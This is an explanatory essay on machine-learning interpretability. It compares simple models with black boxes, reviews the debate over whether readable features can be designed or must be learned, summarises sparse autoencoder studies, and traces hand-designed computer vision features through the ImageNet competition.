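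These results count against the claim that a simple model usually suffices, if "a simple model" means a linear model on the table's existing columns. Rudin has some good replies. Elo counts wins but ignores their size. On BeyondArena's classification tasks, the best method for each data set has on average 31 percent less error than the linear model and 21 percent less than CatBoost, which implies that the linear model makes roughly 15 percent more error than CatBoost. That difference matters, but some users would accept it. The benchmarks also fix the features in advance, so they leave out the cycle of reading a model and repairing the data that helped in New York. Finally, Rudin recommends a modern additive model or an optimised small tree, not a plain linear model.

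These replies would be more convincing with quantitative evidence. The New York project is a single case, and a team that repaired its features could also use them in CatBoost.

The gaps are much smaller in lending, where Rudin's case is strongest. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 data sets of loan defaults. The foundation model TabPFN-3 came first with an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best of the older methods. Out of a thousand pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, TabPFN-3 would correctly rank about 14 more than CatBoost.

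TabPFN-3 also predicted too few defaults in all 14 data sets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. The average default rate was about 22 percent, so roughly one default in sixteen was missing from the forecast, which matters to a bank that has to set money aside for losses. Logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points, because the standard way of fitting it makes its average prediction on the training data equal the observed default rate.

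### Networks that point at birds

In *Interpretable Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, Rudin describes a spectrum of problems, from tables, where every feature means something by itself, to raw data such as pixels or bits of a sound wave, where no single feature does. Rudin recommends small trees and additive models for tables, and interpretable neural networks for raw data.

The main example is ProtoPNet, which classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, called prototypes. It measures how similar each prototype is to the best-matching patch of the new photograph, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results for each species. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the closest prototype had a similarity of 6.499 and a weight of 1.180, so it added 7.669 points. The red-bellied woodpecker got 32.7 points in total and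 the red-cockaded woodpecker 16.9.

On a standard set of images of 200 bird species, ordinary networks were between 74.6 and 82.3 percent accurate, depending on the design, and single prototype networks were between 76.1 and 80.2 percent accurate. Combining several prototype networks gave 84.8 percent. Rudin concludes that interpretable vision models can be as accurate as black boxes. The single prototype networks come close to the ordinary ones, but the 84.8 percent figure would need to be compared with the accuracy of several black boxes combined.

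ProtoPNet is good evidence that a vision network need not be entirely opaque, but not that people can specify the features. Training sets both the prototypes and the millions of weights that determine what counts as similar. A reader can check that 6.499 × 1.180 is 7.669 but can't find out where 6.499 came from. The patches might match in colour, in texture or in the angle of the beak. Even Rudin's 2018 paper says only that the first prototype for a clay-coloured sparrow "seems to be comparing the bird's face". The features aren't stated in code or in words, so the reader has to guess what the prototype has in common with the new photograph.

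Rudin describes vision as a field where the representation has to be constructed, so her position on raw data is quite close to the view that networks must learn the features first.

A later system for mammograms uses more human input. Radiologists describe the edge of a breast mass with terms such as "spiculated" (with spikes radiating outwards) and "circumscribed" (with a clear border). The system first uses prototypes to predict the type of edge, then combines the scores in a linear model to predict whether the mass is malignant. Radiologists also marked the relevant regions on a small number of the training images, which discouraged the network from using irrelevant parts of the image. In preliminary results, the system performed at least as well as a black box. Doctors named the features, but a network still had to learn to measure them, much as in a concept bottleneck model.

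### When a linear model is hard to read

Zachary Lipton doubts that simple models are always the readable ones. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), he distinguishes two properties: a person can work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time, and every input and weight has an intuitive meaning. A linear model with thousands of features lacks the first property, and one with heavily engineered features lacks the second. Lipton thinks that when the data are raw, a linear model often needs such features to approach a neural network's accuracy. In his own work on medical records, linear models approached a network's performance only by using features that were hard to interpret, while the network started from measurements that a doctor would recognise.

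One data set in the credit benchmark has 2,986 columns. Before fitting any model to a table this wide, Baesens and colleagues compressed it to at most 99 new columns, each a weighted combination of the old ones. A logistic regression on those combinations is still a linear model with at most 99 inputs, but no loan officer could say what any input means.

Even with plain features, a simple model's weights can mislead. Lipton's example is flu vaccination, whose weight can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age. Suppose the vaccine halves the risk of flu, from 40 to 20 percent for old people and from 10 to 5 percent for young people. If 900 of 1,000 old people and 100 of 1,000 young people get the vaccine, then 185 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 130 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A model without age would give vaccination a positive weight.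 Although the model is easy to follow, a reader who took that weight at face value would wrongly conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

Lipton and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. Rudin's claim requires meaningful features, and a survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), likewise says that the interpretability of linear models depends on them. This requirement is easy to meet in credit scoring. Lipton notes in the revised *Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that FICO uses logistic regression for its scores and gives interpretability as a reason. But Lipton also warns that when the data is raw, the feature engineering that makes a linear model accurate can also make it unreadable.

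### Why you see a 2

People who defend opaque models sometimes point out that humans are opaque too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, observed in a 2018 video that people can't explain exactly how they decide whether a handwritten figure is a 2. It may therefore seem unfair to demand an explanation from a program when nobody demands one from a person.

*Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn’t excuse…*, by Jessica Hullman, quotes a reply from the statistician Keith O'Rourke. He accepts that people can't explain how they see a 2, but argues that a prediction model is an abstraction built for a purpose, and that people can understand an abstraction even when they can't understand the reality behind it. For example, a navigator can treat the Earth as flat over short distances and use the simple geometry of triangles on a plane. Over long distances the errors become too large,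 and the navigator needs the harder geometry of a sphere, which is still not a full description of the Earth.

This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness. People build models and choose which ones to use, so they can reasonably ask for one they understand, regardless of how their own minds work. Hullman agrees with much of this but is unsure how far the point about abstractions goes. Each unit of a neural network is also a simple abstraction, and a person who understands the units one at a time may still understand very little about the whole network.

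A simple model, like a flat map on a short voyage, is good enough when its user can tolerate its errors. O'Rourke gives no reason to think that a model simple enough to understand would be accurate enough to recognize a 2, and he acknowledges that in some applications simple models have yet to match black boxes. People's inability to explain what they see doesn't settle whether such a model is possible, just as cyclists' inability to explain how they balance didn't show that there was no formula for it.

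## The view that features must be learned first and named afterwards

A third view, between these two, is that readable features may exist for tasks such as recognising a wheel, but people may be able to find them only by training a network and then looking inside it. This would explain why engineers failed where networks succeeded, without implying that what the networks found is beyond human understanding. The view needs evidence both that training is the only practical way to find the features and that people can name them afterwards.

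Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their builders intend, have argued for years, mostly on LessWrong, about whether training is necessary. In their view, the answer determines whether anyone could build capable AI from parts that people can inspect.

### Typing in the world or learning it

A system that understands the world has to know that tyres are usually black. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, considers two ways to give it that fact. People could write it into the source code, but they would also have to write in a vast number of other facts, along with exceptions such as muddy tyres, and the code would become too long to understand. Otherwise, the code must define a learning algorithm that picks up the fact from data. That algorithm might be short and clear, but the system it produces can still be opaque, as happened with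 GPT-3, a language model from 2020 whose learning algorithm was also short and clear.

The main problem with typing in facts is the labour, since each fact would be as easy to read as the ones about balloons. A learner collects regularities with little labour, but they are hard to read because it stores them without labels, as something like "patterns 40 and 7,012 together make pattern 311 a little more likely".

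*Research Agenda*, a 2025 plan for building a readable model of the world, tries to escape the dilemma. It accepts that programs made of explicit rules and symbols are bad at learning, because the right one is hard to find, but a different kind of learner could still write its final result as symbols. It proposes looking for the shortest description of a huge body of data in a language such as Python. The hope is that this description would proceed in steps, each simple given the ones before it, much as people understand an economy through its companies and a company through its staff.

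Nobody has shown that the shortest description would look like this. *Glass box learners want to be black box*, another LessWrong essay, predicts the opposite, because a description that is as short as possible has no pattern left to exploit and so looks like random noise to a reader. The 2,060-byte digit recogniser gives limited support to this prediction, since it has few coefficients and they mean nothing to people.

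Some researchers already have programs learn models of simulated worlds and write them as code. *One Life to Learn* (2025) describes one such system and gives the usual reason for using code, which is that people can read, edit and check it. But Courtis, Li and Sanner point out in *OPINE-World* (2026) that earlier systems of this type learn quickly when somebody supplies the symbols, and that this is not enough when the symbols are unknown. Whoever supplies the symbols is supplying the features, and finding the features is the hard part of recognising a wheel.

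### A tree that nobody could find

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that a much more readable alternative to large networks probably doesn't exist. Its evidence is that networks have outperformed hand-built programs and that every intelligent animal relies on a huge number of simple connected units. The essay adds that matrices are the easiest of these systems to study, because their units compute in step and a researcher can copy any weight. In a brain, cells fire at different times, and measuring the strength of a single connection is difficult.

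One reader objected that this argument undermines itself, because if researchers can translate a network into a readable program, somebody could have written that program directly.

The essayist replied with an example about decision trees. Many networks use units that output the weighted sum of their inputs or zero, whichever is larger. Once you know which units output zero, the rest of the network reduces to a linear formula. A decision tree can therefore copy the network exactly by testing the units one at a time and putting the right formula at each leaf. With 300 units, the tree could have up to 2³⁰⁰ leaves, or about 10⁹⁰, and no algorithm that builds trees from scratch could plausibly find it. So an equivalent program can exist even if no one can find it directly.

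That is correct, but a tree with 10⁹⁰ leaves isn't readable either, so it doesn't show that *readable* programs are hard to find. Chess is a better test. Programmers once wrote by hand the functions that judge a chess position, and kept refining them until neural networks replaced them. Another participant in the debate took this as a sign that building features by hand is slower than training, but not hopelessly slow. The example is limited, though, because a chess program receives the board with every piece already labelled, so the programmers never had to define a bishop in terms of pixels.

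*A Dialogue on AGI* presents the disagreement through two imaginary researchers, who argue about whether people could work out the algorithm for intelligence in human DNA. One thinks the chance is 95 percent, because a single programmer wrote the Python interpreter, a program of about a megabyte. The other says 1 percent, because someone who can write a megabyte of code can't necessarily decipher an arbitrary megabyte produced by someone else or by evolution. Neither estimate is based on data. The second researcher's comparison is probably too pessimistic for visible features such as wheels, because these features are not arbitrary programs and people already have words for many of them.

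### Why people can read what they design

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that using deep learning does not mean losing a readable alternative, because people, not the model, supply the names in a diagram like the one with rain and a sprinkler. It even suggests that it is lucky neural networks are winning, because their parts have no labels that could mislead people.

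Besides the point about size, its critics reasonably noted that a program that reasons over a diagram uses a rule of inference people chose, so researchers only have to decipher the diagram's contents. With a network, they have to discover the rule too. The critics also noted that people have written very large models that they can read piece by piece, such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates light. But these models cover subjects people already understood. Physicists knew how light bounces before anyone programmed it, and nobody has an equivalent theory of what makes an image look like a cat.

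*Search versus design* argues that human-built programs are readable because people design each part so that it can be described simply and accurately. A programmer using a database, for example, can think about rows and tables and ignore how the bits move around. Machine learning instead searches through possible programs and selects only for good results. Most programs that give good results are tangled, so the search nearly always ends at a tangled one.

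The essay's example is a network that sorts lists of whole numbers and gets every test list right. You still wouldn't trust it with people's lives, because some future list will be longer than any in the test. To check the network, you would study what each layer does, write it down in something like ordinary code, and then examine the code, so the features are learned first and named afterwards. This would be a waste of time for sorting, since people already know short procedures that work. But nobody knows how to design a program that tells cats from dogs, and the essay expresses the hope that researchers can eventually automate design so that it benefits from computing power as much as training does.

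Based on the debate, training is likely the fastest way to get good features, but it is unclear whether it is the only way. It is easier to test whether people can name the features afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Some units in a network are easy to name. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* mentions one that responds to Pokémon and another that responds to Catholicism. But single units often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network holds more features than it has units, and stores each feature as a pattern across many units.

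A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these patterns. It takes the activity of one layer and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Let h be the list of numbers that the layer's units output for some input. The autoencoder computes

z = σ(W h + b) and ĥ = D z + c

Here z lists how much of each dictionary entry to use, the columns of D are the entries themselves, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The function σ sets negative amounts to zero. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to reduce

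loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared errors, m is the number of entries and α sets the price of using them.

Suppose a layer has two units that output (3, 4). The dictionary has three entries, each of length one: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3A + 4B and 5C rebuild the activity exactly. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for using A and B but 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for using C alone, so training favours C. It even favours 4.95C over 5C, because the added error of 0.05² = 0.0025 is less than the 0.005 reduction in the penalty. A sparse autoencoder of this kind therefore loses some accuracy by design. Newer types drop the penalty and keep only the largest few amounts, for example the top 64.

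Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying what its entries should mean. To name an entry, a researcher or a language model looks at the texts or images on which it is most active and writes down what they have in common.

### How many features, and what they leave out

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 73,728 entries for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and one of 131,072 entries for one layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released dictionaries for the whole Gemma 3 family, up to the model with 27 billion weights.

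These figures don't measure how many features a network has, because the researcher picks the size of the dictionary in advance. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 entries for every number in the layer's activity. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) instead built each feature from a small group of existing units, and set the number at only 100 to 400 features per layer. They had a language model name each feature, then write sentences that fitted the name and sentences that didn't. More than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to the sentences that fitted. This test is lenient, because a feature with a meaningless name would pass about half the time, but the result shows that nameable features don't require an enormous dictionary.

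How much a dictionary misses depends on how you measure it. The standard measure is explained variance, the share of the variation in a layer's activity that the reconstruction reproduces. It was about 85 percent for the Gemma layer. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got 83 to 90 percent on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which left 10 to 17 percent of the variation unexplained.

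A good reconstruction can also use the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activity built from known patterns. They generated 3,200 random patterns of 100 numbers each and added about 20 together at a time, with some patterns far more common than others. Then they trained four types of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true patterns, and the best recovered 43 percent. When every pattern was equally common, the best type recovered 99.9 percent, but another recovered just 3 of the 3,200.

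Nearly all the patterns that the sparse autoencoders recovered were common ones, which casts doubt on the hope of listing everything a network knows. Lillicrap and Kording argued that much of the useful knowledge about objects lies in a long tail of rarely needed facts, and this experiment suggests that sparse autoencoders are worst at finding those. Recovery rates could be quite different in real networks, which may not store features as random patterns.

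### Whether the names are right

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) scored the names of about 32,000 features from a small language model. The score measured how well each name could be used to predict which of 200 passages activated its feature, where half of the passages did. The average was 0.72, and guessing would give about 0.5, so many of the names are only rough guides. A quarter of the names scored above 0.8, and the name of a feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often", scored 0.94.

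Even a high score may not mean much, because a language model can find a plausible name for features that training has had much less chance to shape. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries while holding part of them at or near random values. The names of the resulting features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal dictionaries. This doesn't show that the normal features are random. In one version each entry could still turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning, and in every version the rest of the autoencoder trained as usual.

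People have similar trouble. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied six vision networks with 377 participants. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, with the active regions marked, and an artificial image designed to activate it as much as possible. Some participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond, while others described the feature in words.

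| Network | Locating the feature (50 = chance) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (trained on labelled photographs) | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

So people can usually tell roughly where a feature will respond. But they were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they were worst at locating and agreed on least. The four general-purpose networks in the lower rows all did worse than the older one trained on labels, and a network's performance on other visual tasks didn't predict how readable its features were. With only six networks, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but its results give no reason to expect features to become readable on their own as networks improve.

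### Whether two training runs find the same features

If a network has one true list of features, two autoencoders trained on it from different random starting points should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 entries, and only 30 percent of the features matched, meaning that their directions lay within about 45 degrees of each other. On a much smaller network with a smaller dictionary, 42 percent matched. Even after nine runs, about 35 percent of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good names, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of American court cases, whose closest counterpart in another run responded to short pieces of longer words.

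Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but not the list of features the network uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they trained 96 autoencoders of the same type on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 percent of the features turned up in nearly every run, and about 10 percent in almost none. Their criterion for a match was a little looser than Paulo and Belrose's and their dictionary was smaller, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The repeatable features also contributed most to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's ability to predict the next word. Deleting the unrepeatable ones hardly affected either, even when the researchers deleted four times as many of them to compensate for their rarity.

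Together, the unrepeatable features covered much the same region of the network's activity in every run, so they weren't simply noise, but each run divided that region differently. Two accurate maps of a town can differ in the same way if one gives distances north and east and the other gives them along the two main streets, since neither pair of directions is the true one.

The type of autoencoder matters as well:

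| Type | Active entries | Explained variance | Found in nearly every run | Found in almost none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price on entries | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Keep the largest 32 | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Keep the largest 64 | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Keep the largest 80 | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Learned threshold for each entry | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The type with the most repeatable features reconstructs the activity worst. More training helped, but about 8 percent of the features in the main setting were still unrepeatable after training on ten billion words and word fragments.

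As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Its features could still get high naming scores, but hardly any of them recurred between runs. This lack of recurrence is the best evidence here that trained networks contain definite structure for people to find. Since even an untrained network's features could score well, a high naming score is weak evidence that a feature belongs to that structure.

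### Whether a dictionary is a feature list

Dictionaries of 131,072 entries for each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers would together hold about 4.2 million features. Each entry is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the autoencoder needs about as many again to detect it. The total is more than a billion numbers per layer and about 34 billion across all layers, over four times as many as in the network itself. The network still has to run, because the autoencoder takes the network's activity as its input. By the measure C(ε), which counts extractors, naming the features this way makes the description several times longer.

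As the field guide to birds showed, a long list of features can still be interpretable if each prediction uses only a few entries. In the main GPT-2 experiment, 64 of 16,384 entries were active at each word or word fragment, and a patient person could read 64 names. But those names would describe only what one layer holds at that point, not how the remaining layers use it.

For a single narrow task, someone could pick a few relevant entries and fit a small linear model to them. The result would be interpretable from the features onwards, as it is when a doctor reports a uterine scar, except that a network would report the features. Korznikov and colleagues ran a standard test of how well individual entries pick out concepts such as the sentiment of a sentence. Normal dictionaries scored 0.72 and partly random ones 0.69, so learning the dictionary improved the score very little on that test.

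Researchers have partly changed direction in response to results like these. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the Google team behind the release has deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, though it hopes others will find the tools useful. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by Goodfire, acknowledges that current methods treat features as straight directions, while networks also seem to arrange information along curved surfaces. Goodfire, which develops tools for studying networks, wants to use named features to steer training. It describes a wide range of options between accepting any program that gives the right answers and writing the program by hand.

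To do without the network, a person must be able to take a feature the network found and write a procedure that computes it from the raw input. People have learned some ideas from game-playing networks, but none of these studies of dictionaries includes an attempt to write such procedures. Some would be easy to write. For example, both of Paulo and Belrose's runs found a feature for the percent sign, which one line of code can detect. But in GPT-2, features that respond to particular strings of characters were much more common among the unrepeatable features, which contributed least to the network's predictions. The repeatable features more often had names that referred to phrases, grammatical roles or broad groups of meanings, which are much harder to define in terms of characters.

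## Computer vision: how far hand-designed features went

Engineers tried to write features by hand long before anyone could read them out of a trained network, and much of that effort went into images. In 1963 Lawrence Roberts, a graduate student at MIT, described a program that found the straight edges in photographs of solid blocks and fitted cubes, wedges and hexagonal prisms to them. Around 1980 Rodney Brooks, who later replied to Sutton, built ACRONYM, a system that described aircraft as simple joined tubes and slabs and looked for their outlines in aerial photographs. Designs like these went from edges to outlines, then to solid parts, and finally to the name of the object.

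The first step kept failing on ordinary photographs. A shadow makes a strong edge where no object ends, and a grey coat against a grey wall may make no edge at all. A few missing or false edges make the program join the wrong outlines and then search for parts that aren't there. From the late 1990s, many designers stopped tracing outlines and instead added up edge directions over small regions, so a false edge changed a total only slightly and had little further effect.

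### SIFT and HOG

SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe introduced in 1999, describes a small patch of a picture with 128 numbers. It divides the patch into 16 squares and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each square. Lowe's program picks out distinctive spots and measures the patch around each one relative to the spot's size and main direction, so the numbers stay nearly the same when the camera moves closer or tilts. This makes SIFT very good at finding the same cereal box in two photographs. Recognising a category is harder, because photographs of two different dogs have much less in common than two photographs of the same box.

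HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) applies a similar idea to a regular grid over the whole picture. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs designed it in 2005 to detect pedestrians. Sen, Maiti and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Engineering is Not Dead*, set out the calculation. Write I(x, y) for the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y. The program subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right one, and the neighbour above from the one below:

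Gₓ = I(x+1, y) − I(x−1, y) and Gᵧ = I(x, y+1) − I(x, y−1)

The strength of the edge at that pixel is M = √(Gₓ² + Gᵧ²), and its direction is the angle of the arrow (Gₓ, Gᵧ). The program then divides the picture into cells, often 8 by 8 pixels. Within each cell, it adds each pixel's edge strength to one of nine 20-degree bins, according to the edge's direction. Finally, it divides each of the nine totals by the square root of the sum of their squares.

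Suppose a patch has three rows of brightnesses 20, 20, 80, 80 and a bottom row of 100, 100, 160, 160. It gets brighter from left to right, and brighter again at the bottom. Only the four middle pixels have neighbours on all sides:

| Middle pixels | Gₓ | Gᵧ | Strength | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper two | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0° |
| Lower two | 60 | 80 | 100 | 53° |

The bin for 0 to 20 degrees gets 60 + 60 = 120, the bin for 40 to 60 degrees gets 100 + 100 = 200, and the other seven stay empty. Dividing each total by the square root of 120² + 200², about 233, gives the patch's description: 0.51 in the first bin, 0.86 in the third and zero elsewhere.

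These steps build in several things that people know about photographs. A brighter exposure that adds 30 to every pixel leaves the differences unchanged. Doubling the contrast doubles both totals, but the final division cancels this and gives 0.51 and 0.86 again. The bins stop at 180 degrees and opposite directions share a bin, so a dark coat against a light wall gives the same result as a light coat against a dark one.

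Hand-designed features were nearly enough for detecting pedestrians. Dalal and Triggs computed 3,780 HOG numbers for each window of 64 by 128 pixels and trained a linear model with one weight per number. At two bytes each, the weights would fill about four pages. The model separated people from backgrounds almost perfectly on the existing test pictures, so Dalal and Triggs collected harder ones. The model was also partly readable, because the weights that mattered most traced the outline of the head, shoulders and feet. One template could fit upright people seen from head to toe because they all have roughly the same outline.

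### Pooling patches into a long vector

A cat may be curled up, stretching or half hidden behind a sofa, so no single template fits it. For problems like this, researchers described thousands of small patches and then summarised them with little regard to where in the picture they lay. The summary that usually worked best was the Fisher vector. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, in *Return of the Devil in the Details*, built theirs as follows:

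1. Compute a SIFT description every three pixels at seven sizes, and compress each one from 128 numbers to 80.
2. Group the descriptions from the training pictures into 256 overlapping clusters, each representing a typical kind of patch.
3. For a new picture, record how its patches differ on average from the centre of each cluster they resemble, and how their spread differs from the cluster's usual spread. This gives 2 × 256 × 80 = 40,960 numbers.
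4. Do this for the whole picture, for three strips and for four quarters. The eight regions give 8 × 40,960 = 327,680 numbers.

The third step is easier to follow with one number per patch. Suppose two clusters have centres at 2 and 10, and a picture's patches measure 3, 3 and 10. The patches near the first centre average 1 above it, and the patch near the second is exactly on it, so the first half of the summary is (1, 0).

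People designed nearly all of this procedure, except that the compression and the clusters come from data, so Chatfield and colleagues call such methods "largely handcrafted". Yet hardly anyone could read the output. One entry might mean that, in the middle strip, patches resembling cluster 83 had slightly less than usual of the 17th compressed component. Lipton warns that heavy feature engineering can make a linear model unreadable, and this is a clear example.

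The combining rule is also long. A linear classifier that sorts vectors of this length into 1,000 categories needs about 328 million weights, over five times as many as the network that beat the Fisher vector in 2012. By the measure C(ε), such a system can therefore have a longer description than a neural network, even though its hand-written extractors are short.

### The ImageNet competition, 2010 to 2012

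The annual ImageNet competition tested these methods on the benchmark's 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million photographs from the web for training. Each picture had one official label, although a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple. The organisers therefore let a program give five labels and counted an error only if none of them was right. Their history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives the following error rates:

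| Year | System | Features | Error with five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (winner) | SIFT and a texture measure, encoded into long vectors | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (winner) | Long pooled vectors, compressed | 25.8% |
| 2012 | ISI (second) | Fisher vectors | 26.2% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (winner) | Learned by a neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (winner) | Learned by several networks | 11.7% |
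| 2014 | GoogLeNet (winner) | Learned by a neural network | 6.7% |

SuperVision, now better known as AlexNet, reached 15.3 percent error with extra training pictures. The contest's pictures and categories changed somewhat in the early years, so small differences between years mean little. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) gives a fairer comparison on the 2010 test pictures, reporting 17.0 percent error for its network and 25.7 percent for the best published system based on SIFT and Fisher vectors.

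The hand-designed systems also seem to have stopped improving. In 2012 three teams, at Tokyo, Oxford and Xerox, used Fisher vectors and finished between 26.2 and 27.1 percent, no better than the 2011 winner. One flat year is weak evidence of a ceiling, but it suggests that no easy improvements to that design remained.

AlexNet took in the raw colour values of each pixel, with only the average subtracted. It had 60 million weights in five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and training took five or six days on two graphics cards. Human knowledge still entered through the training examples. Krizhevsky and colleagues knew that a mirrored picture of a cat still shows a cat, so they cropped and mirrored the pictures, which multiplied the training set by 2,048. They also varied the colour of the lighting.

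Chatfield and colleagues tried similar cropping and mirroring with Fisher vectors and got a similar improvement. Some of AlexNet's lead may therefore have come from the extra cropped and mirrored examples rather than from learned features.

The prologue to a later reprint of the AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives a broader explanation. It makes much the same argument as Sutton, for complicated tasks that combine "many different, noisy cues". It also recalls that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The reviewers had a point, but whether a method gave such insight was a poor predictor of its accuracy.

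AlexNet's first guess was right for 62.5 percent of the 2010 ImageNet test pictures. By 2022 a Google model called CoCa had reached 91.0 percent on the ImageNet benchmark. There may be little left to measure, since Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6 percent of the benchmark's validation labels are wrong.

### Whether better design could have closed the gap

Feature designers had little time to respond. According to the organisers' history, the vast majority of entries used neural networks by 2013. No hand-designed rival has appeared since then, partly because few people kept looking for one. Language models that can write and test image features in bulk have only recently made the search easy again.

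People who designed vision features by hand got the first step, edge detection, right. AlexNet's first layer learned 96 small filters, and many of them have light and dark stripes at various angles, like the edge detectors people had been writing for years. Others respond to blobs of colour. This leaves open how much of the processing after edge detection people could have designed by hand.

The mathematician Stéphane Mallat tried to derive the next steps instead of learning them. His scattering transform starts with wavelets, which are small ripples of a chosen size and direction. Sliding a wavelet ψ₁ over the picture x and ignoring the sign or phase of the result shows where ripples of that kind are strong:

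U₁ = |x ∗ ψ₁|

Averaging U₁ over a neighbourhood gives a number that hardly changes if the object moves slightly. This is close to what SIFT does. But averaging discards the arrangement of the ripples, so the transform applies a second wavelet before averaging:

U₂ = |U₁ ∗ ψ₂|

The features are the averages of U₁ and U₂ for many sizes and directions. They don't depend on training data, and Mallat proved that small shifts and distortions of the picture change them only slightly.

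Scattering features were enough for handwritten digits. In 2013 Joan Bruna and Mallat reported an error of 0.43 percent using them with a fairly simple trained classifier. ImageNet needed more learning. In 2017 Edouard Oyallon, Eugene Belilovsky and Sergey Zagoruyko matched AlexNet with several learned layers on top of a fixed scattering transform. John Zarka, Louis Thiry, Tomás Angles and Mallat later outperformed AlexNet by learning only a single dictionary and a classifier. Their system describes each region's scattering features using a few dictionary entries, much like a sparse autoencoder, but it chooses the entries to help distinguish the categories.

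Mathematically designed operations could therefore replace AlexNet's early layers, and one learned dictionary could replace several later ones. This success for design shows that a network needs to learn less about photographs than its number of layers suggests. But the dictionary and classifier still contain a very large number of learned values that nobody derived from principles. These values presumably encode the facts about particular objects that Lillicrap and Kording expected to be incompressible.

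The older systems also mostly ignored how patches fit together, and BagNets test whether this was a weakness. In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge modified a ResNet-50 so that it processes one small patch at a time. The network scores each patch for every category, and the scores are averaged over all patches regardless of position. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, this matches AlexNet's accuracy. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label is among the top five predictions 87.6 percent of the time.

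A BagNet thus combines patches even more crudely than a Fisher vector, which uses strips and quarters of the image, yet it has about half the error. So the hand-designed systems stayed at 26 percent error because their descriptions of the patches were too poor, or too hard for a linear classifier to use, and not because they pooled local patches.

BagNets' outputs are also partly readable, because a user can see which patches counted towards which label. Brendel and Bethge found that the evidence for "tench", a fish, often came from patches showing fingers against a greenish background, since anglers often pose with their catch. An engineer would be unlikely to list fingers as a feature for recognising fish. As with ProtoPNet's birds, though, the user still has to guess what in a patch produced its score.

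Ordinary networks don't work quite like BagNets. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary networks on 800 photographs in 16 broad categories, removing one kind of information at a time. Twenty people did the same task after seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away the texture, but only 28 percent when the researchers cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76 percent of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures.

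The shuffled pieces were about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the patches that are enough for a BagNet. A standard network apparently either depends on contours that continue from one piece to the next or is misled by the false edges at the cuts. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern procedure kept 62 percent. Networks with nearly the same design can therefore rely on quite different properties of a photograph, which suggests that there is no single list of features that object recognition needs.

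SIFT and HOG measure roughly this kind of contour. So the designers seem to have chosen a sensible kind of property but to have lacked a way to specify which combinations of contours matter for each object.

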